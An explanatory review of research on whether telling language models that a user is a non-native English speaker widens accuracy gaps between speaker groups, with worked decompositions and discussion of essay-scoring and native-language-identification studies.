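# Does telling a language model a user's native language widen the performance gap between speaker groups?

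## What is being asked and how it is measured

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people who write to them in English grew up speaking another language, and researchers have tested whether these users get answers as good as those native speakers get. The question here is whether telling the model about a user's language background widens the difference between the two groups.

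In an example from *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2025), a native and a non-native English speaker each wrote three possible reasons, lettered A to C, why the sentence "We eat many people" makes no sense, with C as the best one. The native speaker's C was that humans do not eat each other because that would be cannibalism. The non-native speaker's B was "People can't be eaten", and their C was "Eating people is a crime". GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly picked C from the first list but wrongly picked B from the second. Now suppose an experimenter runs the second list again, word for word, but adds a line before it stating that the writer is a non-native speaker. If the model does worse with the line than without it over many such lists, the line is the cause, because nothing else has changed.

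### How a model comes to have the information

Disclosure means putting a statement about the user's background into the text the model reads. A user can do this by opening a message with "English isn't my first language". A developer can do it in the system prompt, a block of text that a chat model processes before the user's message. The sample code in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* puts the system prompt in its own field, separate from the user's words. A company with a language-learning app could write in the system prompt that its users are Spanish speakers learning English, and the users might never see it.

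A stored profile can also tell the model a user's native language. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps among the sources that can shape a reply. Experimenters can imitate such a profile with one line of text. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), a study of race and gender, placed a line marked as a memory, such as "User is a Black male", before the question.

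The wording of a disclosure matters as well as its source. "The user is a non-native speaker" states a fact, which may not affect the model's response. Reusens and colleagues used a system prompt that instructs the model to change its behavior: "Respond as if you are interacting with a non-native English speaker". Results from that prompt may not apply to a disclosure that only states the fact.

A model can also infer the information from the way a person writes, without being told. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of what color a football is. The spelling "color" suggests that the writer is American and means a brown ball, while "colour" suggests that the writer is British and means a black and white one.

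English prose can reveal much more than that. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, put a line before a learner's essay saying that the writer's first language is, for instance, Turkish. They add up the log-probabilities the model then assigns to the essay's words, repeat this for every language on a list, and guess the language that makes the essay most probable. They first mask personal names, places and nationalities so that the guess depends mostly on the English. The method works well with Llama 3.1, an openly available model family from Meta. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examines a similar question about student essays. Neither test establishes whether a model uses this information when someone wants help with an email.

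A model that has not been told a user's native language may still have inferred it, which complicates the comparison. Jin and colleagues diagram two paths from the user's text to the answer, one through the meaning of the request and the other through the background that the model infers from the text. Poor answers to non-native writers could come by either path. The model may misunderstand the request, or it may understand the request but adjust the answer to the kind of person who seems to have written it.

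### Nativeness, native language and proficiency

Researchers often confuse three properties of a speaker. A person's native language, or L1 in language research, is the language they learned first. Nativeness is whether they are a native or non-native speaker of English, regardless of which other language they speak. Proficiency is how well they can use English now.

The Council of Europe's *CEFR*, the standard European framework for describing language ability, defines proficiency by what people can do with a language. It divides proficiency into six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2, but treats the boundaries between them as conventional because ability is continuous. It also states that C2 has "no relation whatsoever" to the performance of an idealized native speaker. A Dutch engineer at C2 is therefore a non-native speaker with very high proficiency, and the label "non-native" indicates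 neither that proficiency nor that the engineer's native language is Dutch.

Even people at the same level can have different skills, since someone can spell perfectly but organize their writing badly. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) splits writing fluency into content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling, and grades each from 1 to 4.

Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, found that researchers use "native speaker" variously for a person's language history, proficiency or identity. One of their example profiles is Amy, who was born in Hong Kong, spoke only Cantonese until she was three, and grew up in Toronto. She now uses English for nearly everything and does not consider herself fluent in Cantonese. A prompt that calls her a non-native speaker of English would be accurate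 about her history but misleading about her proficiency, which is close to a native speaker's. Namboodiripad, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding our ROLE*, argue that the category lacks empirical validity, which is a good reason not to read much biology or psychology into it. The experiments still have a point, because users and developers do write "non-native speaker" and one can test how a model responds to the phrase.

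Most experiments tell the model whether the user is a native English speaker, and few name the user's native language. Papers' labels can obscure this. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) lists "English proficiency" among the traits it varies, but its user biographies contrast native with non-native speakers. Results for "non-native" may not apply to "my first language is Korean", which could lead the model to associate the user with a country or culture, or even to reply in a different language.

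Comparisons between particular native languages can also confuse bias with differences in English proficiency. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) points out that proficiency differs between the language groups in TOEFL11, a widely used collection of English test essays by speakers of eleven native languages. A lower average mark for one group could reflect weaker essays, biased scoring, or both.

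### The gap and its parts

Write A(text, label) for accuracy: the percentage of questions a model gets right when the texts come from one group of writers and carry one label. The label may be "native", "non-native" or absent. The baseline gap is the difference with no label:

baseline gap = A(native text, no label) − A(non-native text, no label)

Reusens and colleagues define bias on tasks with an answer key by the same subtraction, with the same task template and the same key for both groups. Under true disclosure each group carries its correct label:

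gap under true disclosure = A(native text, native label) − A(non-native text, non-native label)

Amplification is this second gap minus the baseline gap, so it is positive if disclosure widened the gap and negative if disclosure narrowed it.

The gap under true disclosure mixes two things, because both the text and the label differ between its terms. To separate them, subtract and add A(non-native text, native label), which changes nothing in total:

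gap under true disclosure = [A(native text, native label) − A(non-native text, native label)] + [A(non-native text, native label) − A(non-native text, non-native label)]

The first bracket is the text effect, the difference between writers when the label stays the same. The second is the label effect, the difference between labels when the text stays the same. To measure the middle term, the experimenter has to deliberately mislabel non-native writing as the work of a native speaker. Reusens and colleagues did this with a crossed-label design, running every text once with the true label and once with the false one.

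The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Writers (invented accuracies, %) | No label | Native label | Non-native label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 85 | 86 | 80 |
| Non-native speakers | 82 | 83 | 76 |

The baseline gap is 85 − 82 = 3 points. Under true disclosure the gap is 86 − 76 = 10, so amplification is 10 − 3 = 7. The text effect is 86 − 83 = 3 and the label effect is 83 − 76 = 7, which together make up the 10-point gap. Amplification and the label effect can differ, and they are equal in this table only because the text effect under the native label happens to equal the baseline gap.

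Another way to split the gap is through A(native text, non-native label). The label effect, now measured on native writing, is 86 − 80 = 6, and the text effect under the non-native label is 80 − 76 = 4. The total is still 10, but the split differs because in these numbers the non-native label lowers A slightly more for non-native writing. A careful report therefore specifies which texts its label effect refers to. With both labels false, the gap is 80 − 83 = −3. The non-native writers score higher in this case because the labels have a larger effect than the writing.

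The text effect includes every difference between the groups' texts, and grammar may be the smaller part of it. In the "We eat many people" example, Reusens and colleagues explain "People can't be eaten" as a direct translation from the writer's first language, with the same meaning as the native speaker's option A, that eating people is physically impossible. But a reader could still defend B as the best answer on that list, so the two writers had produced somewhat different questions. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by having a model translate the same Chinese requests into English at set levels of fluency, which keeps the intended meaning roughly constant. The limitation is that real non-native speakers did not write the English texts.

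The gap can widen because answers to native speakers improve or because answers to non-native speakers get worse. In the table, true disclosure moves the native group from 85 to 86 and the non-native group from 82 to 76, so nearly all the widening comes from worse answers to non-native speakers. If the native group instead rose from 85 to 92 and the non-native group stayed at 82 (again, invented numbers), the gap would still go from 3 to 10, but non-native speakers would be no worse off. Distinguishing these cases requires the run without labels, because comparing "native" with "non-native" directly doesn't show whether one label helps or the other harms.

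Some studies hold the text fixed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short user biographies before the same multiple-choice questions, and ran the questions without a biography as a control. This measures a label effect, and comparison with the control shows which biography changed the score. Because the experiment includes no writing by the users themselves, it has no text effect and no baseline gap between groups of writers, and it cannot show how large the gap between actual speakers would become. Zhou and colleagues change the writing without disclosing anything about the user. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both a stated biography and the dialect of the request, though for Black, Singaporean and White users instead of native and non-native speakers.

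Amplification is harder to measure precisely than either gap because it combines four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the four scores were independent, the standard error of amplification would be about 2.5 points, so an observed amplification of 4 points could easily be chance. Running the same texts with and without labels usually reduces this error, since a question that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other.

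### What counts as a worse answer

Accuracy suits tasks with an answer key, but measuring it requires a rule for what counts as an answer. Reusens and colleagues accept a classification only if the model followed the instructions or if they can determine its choice automatically. A model that discusses two options and never chooses one gets no credit, even if the discussion is sensible. A native-language label that makes responses wordier could therefore lower accuracy without reducing the model's ability to do the task.

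The refusal rate is the share of questions the model declines to answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues code each response as correct, incorrect or refused. For science questions, they calculate accuracy as the number of correct responses divided by the total, so refusals lower it. For example, a hypothetical model that gives 80 correct answers, 15 wrong answers and 5 refusals has an accuracy of 80% on all questions and about 84% on those it answered. Two groups can differ on the first figure but match on the second, in which case the harm comes from withheld answers rather than false ones.

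Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers often ask another model to grade it. In Reusens and colleagues' study, the judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored fluency from 1 to 3 and coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. To check the judge, they graded 100 examples by hand and found a correlation of 81.3% with its scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement after allowing for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.56. Zhou and colleagues also checked their judge on 100 responses, and its marks had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human raters. They gave the judge a clean reference translation of each request to keep clumsy wording in the request from affecting the mark for the reply.

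That level of agreement is enough to detect large differences between groups. A small difference could be hidden by noise or come from the judge's own preferences. The results also depend on what counts as a good reply. Jin and colleagues count some tailoring as a benefit, such as telling American and British users about the sport each calls football, and some as a harm, such as giving poorer students worse help. A judge told to rate fluency and coherence may give a low mark to a plain, slow explanation even when a learner of English wanted one.

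## Differences between speaker groups when the model is told nothing

Any amplification adds to the baseline gap, so it helps to know how large that gap is and what causes it. Reusens and colleagues measured it for real native and non-native writers alongside their label experiment. Three other studies gave the model no information about the user and still found that results varied with the way people write. None of the three compared the help that real native and non-native speakers get from an assistant, so their evidence about the baseline gap is indirect.

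### Less fluent requests get weaker answers

Zhou and colleagues published *Lost in Translation* in September 2026 with a dataset called FABLE, built from real messages people sent to chatbots asking for help with writing, such as editing a text, drafting an email or composing a story. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, translated the Chinese messages into English at set levels on each of the five fluency dimensions. One request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level, while at the highest the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". After automatic filtering, FABLE contained 190,911 English variants.

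The researchers ran 5,000 of the variants through 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some were recent, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, but the largest had about 70 billion parameters, and none was a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 5.

One extra point of fluency on the four-point scale goes with 0.04 to 0.14 extra points of reply quality, depending on the dimension, with larger effects for content and mechanics. A weak writer is often weak on several dimensions at once. If the effects add up, as the regression assumes, someone one point lower on each of content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics would get replies 0.26 to 0.46 points lower in quality. That is more than the roughly 0.21 points that go with a tenfold increase in model size, such as from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters. The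 sum leaves out organization because its scores were too closely correlated with the others for the regression to separate its effect.

The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but requests with weaker content, organization and vocabulary tended to get replies that were weaker in the same ways. A user who asks for a cover letter in limited English might get one with perfect spelling but a narrow vocabulary. The evidence for this mirroring is narrower than the evidence about quality, because it comes from three fairly small models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). The regression behind this finding also included all five overlapping dimensions, which makes the individual effects unreliable. For example, it associates better grammar in the request with weaker replies, which is implausible as a causal effect.

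A bigger question is whether machine-written variants resemble what learners of English write. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, argues that synthetic essays often lack realistic errors. When Nguyen added learner-like errors to the essays used to train scoring models, the models did better in 11 of 12 comparisons with larger training sets. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) is more encouraging. It had a model imitate beginner and intermediate learners, removed implausible results by hand, and judged that the rest covered a reasonable range of errors. Zhou and colleagues filtered out problems such as repeated phrases and the wrong language, but their filters would not catch an implausible mistake.

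The content dimension has a different problem, which is that translations at the lowest level could lose part of the request. The researchers instructed the translating model to make the ideas at this level vague, off-topic or insufficient to evaluate. If the translation drops the requirement that the email be about 120 words long, the judge still compares the reply with a clean translation that includes it. The reply could then lose marks for ignoring a limit that wasn't in the prompt. Real users with limited English do leave things out and get worse answers as a result. But so would a native speaker who left out the same detail, so this part of the effect isn't a reaction to non-native English.

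Zhou and colleagues had people rate how well 100 translations preserved the original meaning, and the average was 4.13 out of 5. Translations with a lower content level did not get lower ratings, which suggests that the instruction removed less information than its wording implies. But the 100 translations were spread over many combinations of levels, so the sample is too small to rule out a moderate loss at the lowest level. The result for mechanics is easier to trust, because misspelling a word doesn't usually remove a requirement. It is also one of the larger effects, so at least some of the quality difference probably comes from the English itself.

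FABLE therefore supports a text effect for less fluent English, at least for Chinese speakers and writing tasks. It is weaker evidence about nativeness, since a non-native speaker at C2 would write at the top level of the scale and lose little or no performance.

### Essay scores differ by native language

When a model scores an essay, it judges the writer rather than helping them. Essay scoring is useful for research because trained people have often scored the same essays. John Maurice Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (July 2026) uses all 12,100 essays in the TOEFL11 collection, 1,100 for each of 11 native languages. Gayed used a version of Gemma 3, an earlier Google model, that he had trained further on 480 scored essays about two other topics. The model was given each essay, its question and the scoring rubric, but was not told the writer's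 native language.

The model gives scores from 0 to 5 in steps of half a point. ETS, the organization behind the TOEFL, has released only a proficiency band for each essay: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model's score fell in the same band as the human score for 77.79% of the essays. Quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.702. The model was off by two bands on only two essays.

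Within each band, however, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher scores on average than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The difference was 0.21 points for essays rated low, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. The higher scores helped accuracy in the high band and hurt it in the low band. Among essays that ETS rated high, the model's rating matched for 85.6% of those by German speakers but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. Among essays that ETS rated low, it matched more often for the East Asian group (66.0%) than for the European group (48.3%), because the model rated many of the European group's essays medium.

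This might not be bias, because the bands are coarse. Scores of 4 and 5 both count as high, and the European essays may sit nearer the top of each band. That would be unsurprising, since ETS put 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17.1% of the Japanese speakers'.

A rough calculation indicates how much this could explain. If the human scores in each regional group follow a bell curve, the two curves that match the number of essays in each band imply an average difference between the groups within each band, even with a perfectly fair scorer.

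| ETS band | European minus East Asian, model's scores | Difference implied by the bell curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.21 | about 0 |
| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.1 |
| High | 0.30 | about 0.2 |

On these assumptions, real differences in skill would account for over half of the offset in the high band, but little of it in the medium band and almost none in the low band. Mistakes by human raters could account for some of the rest. ETS rated 1.4% of German speakers' essays low, compared with 21.2% of Japanese speakers' essays, so a low rating is more likely to be a mistake for a German speaker than for a Japanese speaker. The model and ETS disagreed most on two essays by French speakers. ETS had rated both low, but Gayed found that they read as proficient writing, although the stored text of each breaks off mid-sentence.

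Gayed concludes that the data can't separate real skill differences from bias. Separating them would require the original ETS scores or a second human rating. He rules out the number of training essays from each group as the cause, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers' essays low for their band and Spanish speakers' essays high. He also notes that Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) found that a version of GPT-3.5 scored German speakers most generously. This is limited confirmation, because their essays came from the same collection as his and the coarse bands could distort both results in the same way.

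Research that rated language and content separately gives better evidence that language can distort a score. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 short physics explanations by ninth graders in Hamburg. An expert had rated each one for understanding and, on a separate scale from 0 to 4, for the quality of its vocabulary and sentence structure. Eleven automated scorers, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, then rated the understanding. For each one-point drop in language quality, the odds that a scorer underrated a student's understanding rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the scorer, though not every scorer's result was statistically significant.

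The students wrote in German, and the study compared stronger with weaker writing, regardless of the student's native language. The scale for understanding had only three levels, so the doubt about coarse bands applies here too. Feser and Tschisgale also cite a 2025 study by Rodrigues and colleagues that found no difference in scoring accuracy between texts by native and non-native speakers.

Some gaps depend on how researchers trained the scorer. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 of their answers, but possible problems with about 200. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a number close to 200, training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1% of the training answers to five science questions. Human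 raters already gave top scores to fewer English learners than other students, and BERT widened that difference by 3.4 to 9.0% of its original size.

The researchers call this "bias amplification", meaning the model's gap minus the human raters' gap. Nobody told the model anything about the students, so it is not amplification in the sense used here. We can also infer little from it about a general chat assistant, which isn't trained for its task on a few hundred scored answers.

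### Bias is larger where the model guesses correctly

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (April 2025), Kaixun Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's reaction to non-native writing involves recognizing the writer's background. They gave GPT-4o essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In one session it guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and could answer "uncertain". In a separate session it scored the essay from 1 to 6 without being given the guess or the student's true background.

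GPT-4o gave a definite guess for at least 97% of the essays on each topic, and 75% to 87% of those guesses were correct. Raw accuracy is a poor measure here, because in five of the six essay sets, 93% to 97% of the students were native speakers. Always guessing "native" on those sets would have been right more often than GPT-4o was, but would never have identified a non-native speaker. The sixth set, about distance learning, is more informative because only three quarters of its writers were native speakers. GPT-4o guessed correctly for 86% of the writers in that set.

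The researchers then compared scoring errors when the guess was right with errors when it was wrong or uncertain. Among correctly identified students, GPT-4o's scores were on average 0.213 points further from the human scores for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the others, they were 0.044 points closer for non-native speakers. In a regression, the interaction between being non-native and being correctly identified was also positive. These results suggest that GPT-4o may treat students worse when it recognizes them as non-native.

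The comparison doesn't separate the effect of GPT-4o recognizing a writer as non-native from the effect of the writing itself. GPT-4o is more likely to recognize a non-native writer when the essay has missing articles and unusual word order, but these features may also make the essay harder to score, regardless of who wrote it.

This problem affects both halves of the comparison. Suppose a scorer doesn't use the writer's background at all, but is off by 0.8 points on essays with many visible language problems and by 0.6 on all others (invented numbers). Where the guess is right, most of the non-native speakers have visible problems and most of the native speakers don't, so errors are up to 0.2 points larger for non-native speakers. Where the guess is wrong, the non-native speakers write like native speakers and the native speakers have the visible problems, so errors are up to 0.2 points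 larger for native speakers. Yang and colleagues found this kind of reversal in the distance-learning essays. Errors were 0.170 points larger for non-native speakers where the guess was right, and 0.253 points larger for native speakers where it was wrong or uncertain. The invented example shows that a scorer can produce this pattern without using the writer's background.

Scorers of this kind make uneven errors. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 22 models on essays by American students and found that all 18 open-weight models pushed scores toward the middle. About 97% of those models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Such a scorer will make larger errors on a group with more essays at the bottom of the scale, even if it gives essays of equal quality the same score.

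The other five sets also have few non-native writers, only 26 to 60 each, and splitting those writers by whether GPT-4o guessed correctly makes the groups smaller still. With groups this small, the results vary between sets. The interaction in the regression is positive and statistically significant in three of the six sets, negative and significant in one, and not significant in the other two.

Pooling the sets doesn't solve this, because 374 of the 561 non-native writers wrote the distance-learning essays. GPT-4o's errors on that topic were also unusually large for native speakers, so the pooled difference may partly reflect the topic. The regression's average error is negative in some sets, so it can't be based on absolute differences between scores, but the paper doesn't specify whether a positive error means a score that is too high or too low.

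GPT-4o is also an old model. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.629 overall. On a related collection of student essays, Rangel and Davalos got 0.748 from Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, although they tested it on only 50 essays. A more accurate scorer leaves less room for errors to differ between groups, but nobody has repeated the comparison by Yang and colleagues with such a model.

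A better test would keep the essay the same and change only what the model is told about the writer. The test could also have the model guess first and then do its task in the same conversation, as Reusens and colleagues did in one experiment.

### How much a label could add

Language models can recognize a writer's native language, even if Yang and colleagues haven't shown that this recognition causes bias. Uluslu and colleagues applied the probability method described earlier to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and identified the native language of TOEFL essay writers, out of nine languages, with 96.0% accuracy. Some of those essays may have been in the model's training data, but accuracy was still 92.0% on a newer collection that was not public when the Llama models came out.

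A true label may add little to what such a model could work out from a long essay. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*. They added a sign-off with a name and address to essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers, then asked models for the writer's native language. When the sign-off matched the writer's real background, the score of Llama 3.3 70B rose only from 96.5 to 100 out of 100, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.7 to 97.8. When the sign-off pointed to the wrong language, the scores fell to 24.6 and 13.6, even though the researchers had instructed the models to ignore such clues. This suggests that a false label can outweigh the evidence in the writing, even for a capable model.

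A writer's native language is harder to detect in shorter and more fluent texts. Uluslu and colleagues found that accuracy often rose steeply between 50 and 150 words, and many questions to an assistant are shorter than that. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) studied abstracts of published research papers, which are usually written in polished English. They gave Qwen3-14B a few examples and asked it to choose among eight language backgrounds, including American and British English. It was right for 37.8% of papers from 2015 or earlier but only 14.5% of papers from 2023 to 2025, barely better than chance. It mostly defaulted to American English. Having an AI model rewrite the abstracts made the background even harder to detect, including for models trained specifically for the task.

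A model that can infer a writer's background also doesn't necessarily use it. When Uluslu and colleagues asked the smaller Llama model to name the writer's language, it was right about half as often as when they compared its probabilities. Its probabilities contained information that it often didn't give when asked.

If a model already infers that a user is a non-native speaker and adjusts its answers, the baseline gap includes that adjustment, and disclosure may widen it very little. This is most likely for long messages in visibly non-native English. A one-line question, or a message from someone like the Dutch engineer at C2, contains much less evidence that the user is a non-native speaker, so disclosure would add new information and could change the answer more.

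## The experiment that told models whether the writer was a native speaker

Reusens and colleagues ran the most direct test of the question so far, using more than 12,000 texts by real native and non-native speakers. On tasks with a right answer, the average performance gap between the groups grew from about 1 percentage point to almost 7 when the models were correctly told whether the writer was a native speaker. Most of that growth came from one of the five models, Claude 3 Sonnet, which began answering English questions in Spanish.

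The study first appeared as a preprint in June 2024, and a revision that October has tables of each model's accuracy under each label. Reusens and colleagues published the final paper in December 2025, with different speaker groups, a new way of grading longer writing, and charts in place of the label tables. The accuracy figures here come from the revised preprint unless attributed to the published paper.

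### How participants wrote the texts

The researchers drew 100 examples from each of ten existing datasets of language tasks. They cut a piece out of every example and asked participants to fill the gap so that a model would arrive at a given answer. In one example, a boy named Charlie and his father are painting a garage, the father turns around and laughs, and Charlie has paint on him from head to toe. The second sentence of the story is missing, and the model has to choose between "Charlie had some trouble controlling the brush" and a sentence the participant writes. The participant's sentence has to fit the story better if the model is supposed to choose it, and clash with the story if not.

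Five of the ten tasks have an objectively right answer. In two of these, the model picks the missing part of a story, and in a third it identifies why a sentence such as "We eat many people" makes no sense. In the other two, it judges whether a sentence explicitly answers a question and whether an answer about a tweet is right. In a sixth, subjective task, the participant writes a food review to match a given number of stars, and the model guesses the number. In the remaining four, the model writes text, such as the end of a story or a news article.

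This method combines real people's English with a known right answer, which ordinary chat logs don't provide. However, participants wrote the fragments on request instead of asking for help they wanted. Most were also short, averaging under 15 words in eight of the ten tasks.

The 124 participants each worked on 20 to 240 examples and earned at least 12.11 euros an hour. Thirty-eight were native English speakers, ten of whom had a second native language. The other 86 included 23 native speakers of Dutch and 11 of Chinese, and the rest had more than 20 other native languages between them. Reusens and colleagues asked the non-native speakers to rate their English, and 72 of the 86 put themselves at C1 or C2, the top two CEFR levels.

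The researchers then read every text and rejected any that was off topic, gave away the answer, broke the required format or showed that the writer had misunderstood the task. About 83% of a typical participant's texts passed. The rate was also 83% for people whose only native language was English, so the check did not reject non-native speakers' texts much more often overall. It left 12,519 texts, 4,264 by native speakers and 8,255 by non-native speakers.

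The check makes the comparison fairer, because a model can't lose points over an unusable text. It also removes some of the confusion caused when real users misread a question or leave something out. The baseline gap in this study is therefore probably smaller than in everyday use, especially for people with limited English.

### The models and the labels

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Qwen1.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. All five date from the first half of 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet was the larger of the two Claude models tested. It is very different from the Sonnet models Anthropic released later.

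Without a label, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." For the native label, the researchers added "Respond as if you are interacting with a native English speaker", and for the non-native label they changed "native" to "non-native". The task definition came next, followed by a scripted assistant reply, "Understood", and then the example containing the participant's text.

The researchers gave the models every text with both labels. The labels differ only by the prefix "non-", so merely adding a sentence to the system prompt can't explain a difference between their results. They ran each condition three times and averaged the results.

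### Accuracy on the objective tasks

The table gives accuracy in percent for the five objective tasks. Each cell shows accuracy on native speakers' texts first, then on non-native speakers' texts. Under false labels, native speakers' texts carried the non-native label, and vice versa.

| Model | No label | True labels | False labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 / 81 | 84 / 81 | 83 / 83 |
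| GPT-4o | 94 / 93 | 94 / 93 | 94 / 93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 / 86 | 87 / 84 | 85 / 86 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87 / 87 | 88 / 63 | 63 / 87 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83 / 82 | 83 / 82 | 83 / 83 |

Sonnet's accuracy was 87% or 88% when the label was "native" and 63% when it was "non-native", regardless of who wrote the text. GPT-4o's accuracy was the same in all three conditions.

The figures below split the gap under true labels into a text effect and a label effect, as described earlier. The label effect is the one for non-native speakers' texts. All figures are in percentage points and were calculated from the preprint's rounded accuracies.

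| Model | Baseline gap | Gap under true labels | Amplification | Text effect | Label effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of all five | 0.8 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Mean without Sonnet | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

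Telling the models whether the writer is a native speaker raises the mean gap across all five from 0.8 to 6.6 points, so the label accounts for most of the gap. Without Sonnet, the mean gap rises only from 1 to 2 points. The five-model average is a poor summary because Sonnet's gap changes by 25 points and no other model's changes by more than 2.

Rounding also makes the smaller effects uncertain. Each accuracy could be off by up to half a point, so an amplification figure, which combines four accuracies, could be off by up to 2 points. The 2-point amplifications for GPT-3.5 and Haiku could each be anywhere from about 0 to 4. Sonnet's 25-point amplification is far too large to come from rounding.

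GPT-3.5 and Haiku have the same amplification, but it affects users differently. Haiku's accuracy was 2 points lower with the non-native label than with no label, whichever group wrote the text, and the native label changed nothing. Non-native speakers were therefore worse off when Haiku got their true label. GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-native speakers' texts was 81% both with no label and with the true one, while its accuracy on native speakers' texts rose from 82% to 84% with the true label. True labels therefore widened GPT-3.5's gap without harming non-native speakers. The native label also raised its accuracy on non-native speakers' texts by 2 points, but these users don't get that benefit when the label is true.

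The false labels are a good test of whether the label matters more than the writing. In the published paper, Reusens and colleagues conclude that the models favor whichever group is labeled native, whether or not the label is true. With false labels, the models did score an average of 4.8 points lower on the native speakers' texts than on the non-native speakers' texts, but the average gap is zero without Sonnet. Of the other four models, only Haiku did better on the non-native speakers' texts, by 1 point. GPT-3.5 and Qwen scored the same on both groups' texts, and GPT-4o did 1 point better on the native speakers' texts.

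The preprint's significance tests make the effect look more general than it is. Without labels, accuracy was significantly higher for the native group with GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen. With true labels, it was significantly higher with all five models. But each test checks only whether one gap differs from zero, not whether labels changed the gap. A significant gap can also be tiny. Without labels, Sonnet's accuracy rounds to 87% for both groups.

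The label effects for Haiku and Sonnet are more convincing than their baseline gaps because they compare results on the same texts, while the baseline gaps compare texts by different people. With roughly 2,100 native and 4,100 non-native texts on these tasks, each baseline gap has a standard error of about 1 point, even before accounting for similarities between texts by the same person. Haiku's 2-point drop and Sonnet's 24-point drop also appeared separately in the native and non-native speakers' texts, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

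### Wrong answers or the wrong format

When Reusens and colleagues read the errors by hand, they found a different problem in each of the three models that the label affected most. Sonnet replied in Spanish to 668 prompts, in French to 25, in Indonesian to 5, and in other languages to a few more. GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the instructions instead of answering. Haiku explained why one option was better than another when it was supposed to give only its choice, and the researchers counted a reply as wrong if it mentioned both options.

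None of these is clearly a failure to understand the question. A reply from Haiku that compares A with B and chooses B may be correct, and so may a reply in Spanish. Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the study's strict scoring rule, which marks correct answers wrong if they are in the wrong form.

By a rough estimate, Sonnet's 700 or so foreign-language replies could account for just under half of its 24-point drop on objective tasks. Those tasks are half of the total and make up about 6,300 texts, so the drop is about 1,500 additional wrong answers. If the count covers only texts by non-native speakers, the replies' share of the drop rises to about 70%. Most of the foreign-language replies came from the task with Charlie and the paint, which makes up about a fifth of the objective texts. Even going from all right to all wrong on that task would have lowered Sonnet's accuracy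 on the objective texts by only about 20 points, so some of the drop must come from other tasks. Sonnet may have explained its choices as Haiku did, but that is a guess.

The star ratings are evidence that the problem was mostly with the form of the answers. Under the non-native label, Sonnet's accuracy on the ratings was 78% for both groups of writers, compared with 77% and 79% without a label. If the label had made Sonnet worse at understanding what people wrote, its ratings would probably have been less accurate too. A problem with form was unlikely to affect them, because the prompt told the model to respond only with the rating, and a digit is the same in Spanish and English.

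The researchers added strict instructions of this kind ("Only respond with…") to eight of the ten tasks because some models weren't following the task definitions. The task with Charlie and the paint had no such instruction. This might be why Sonnet switched languages there, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

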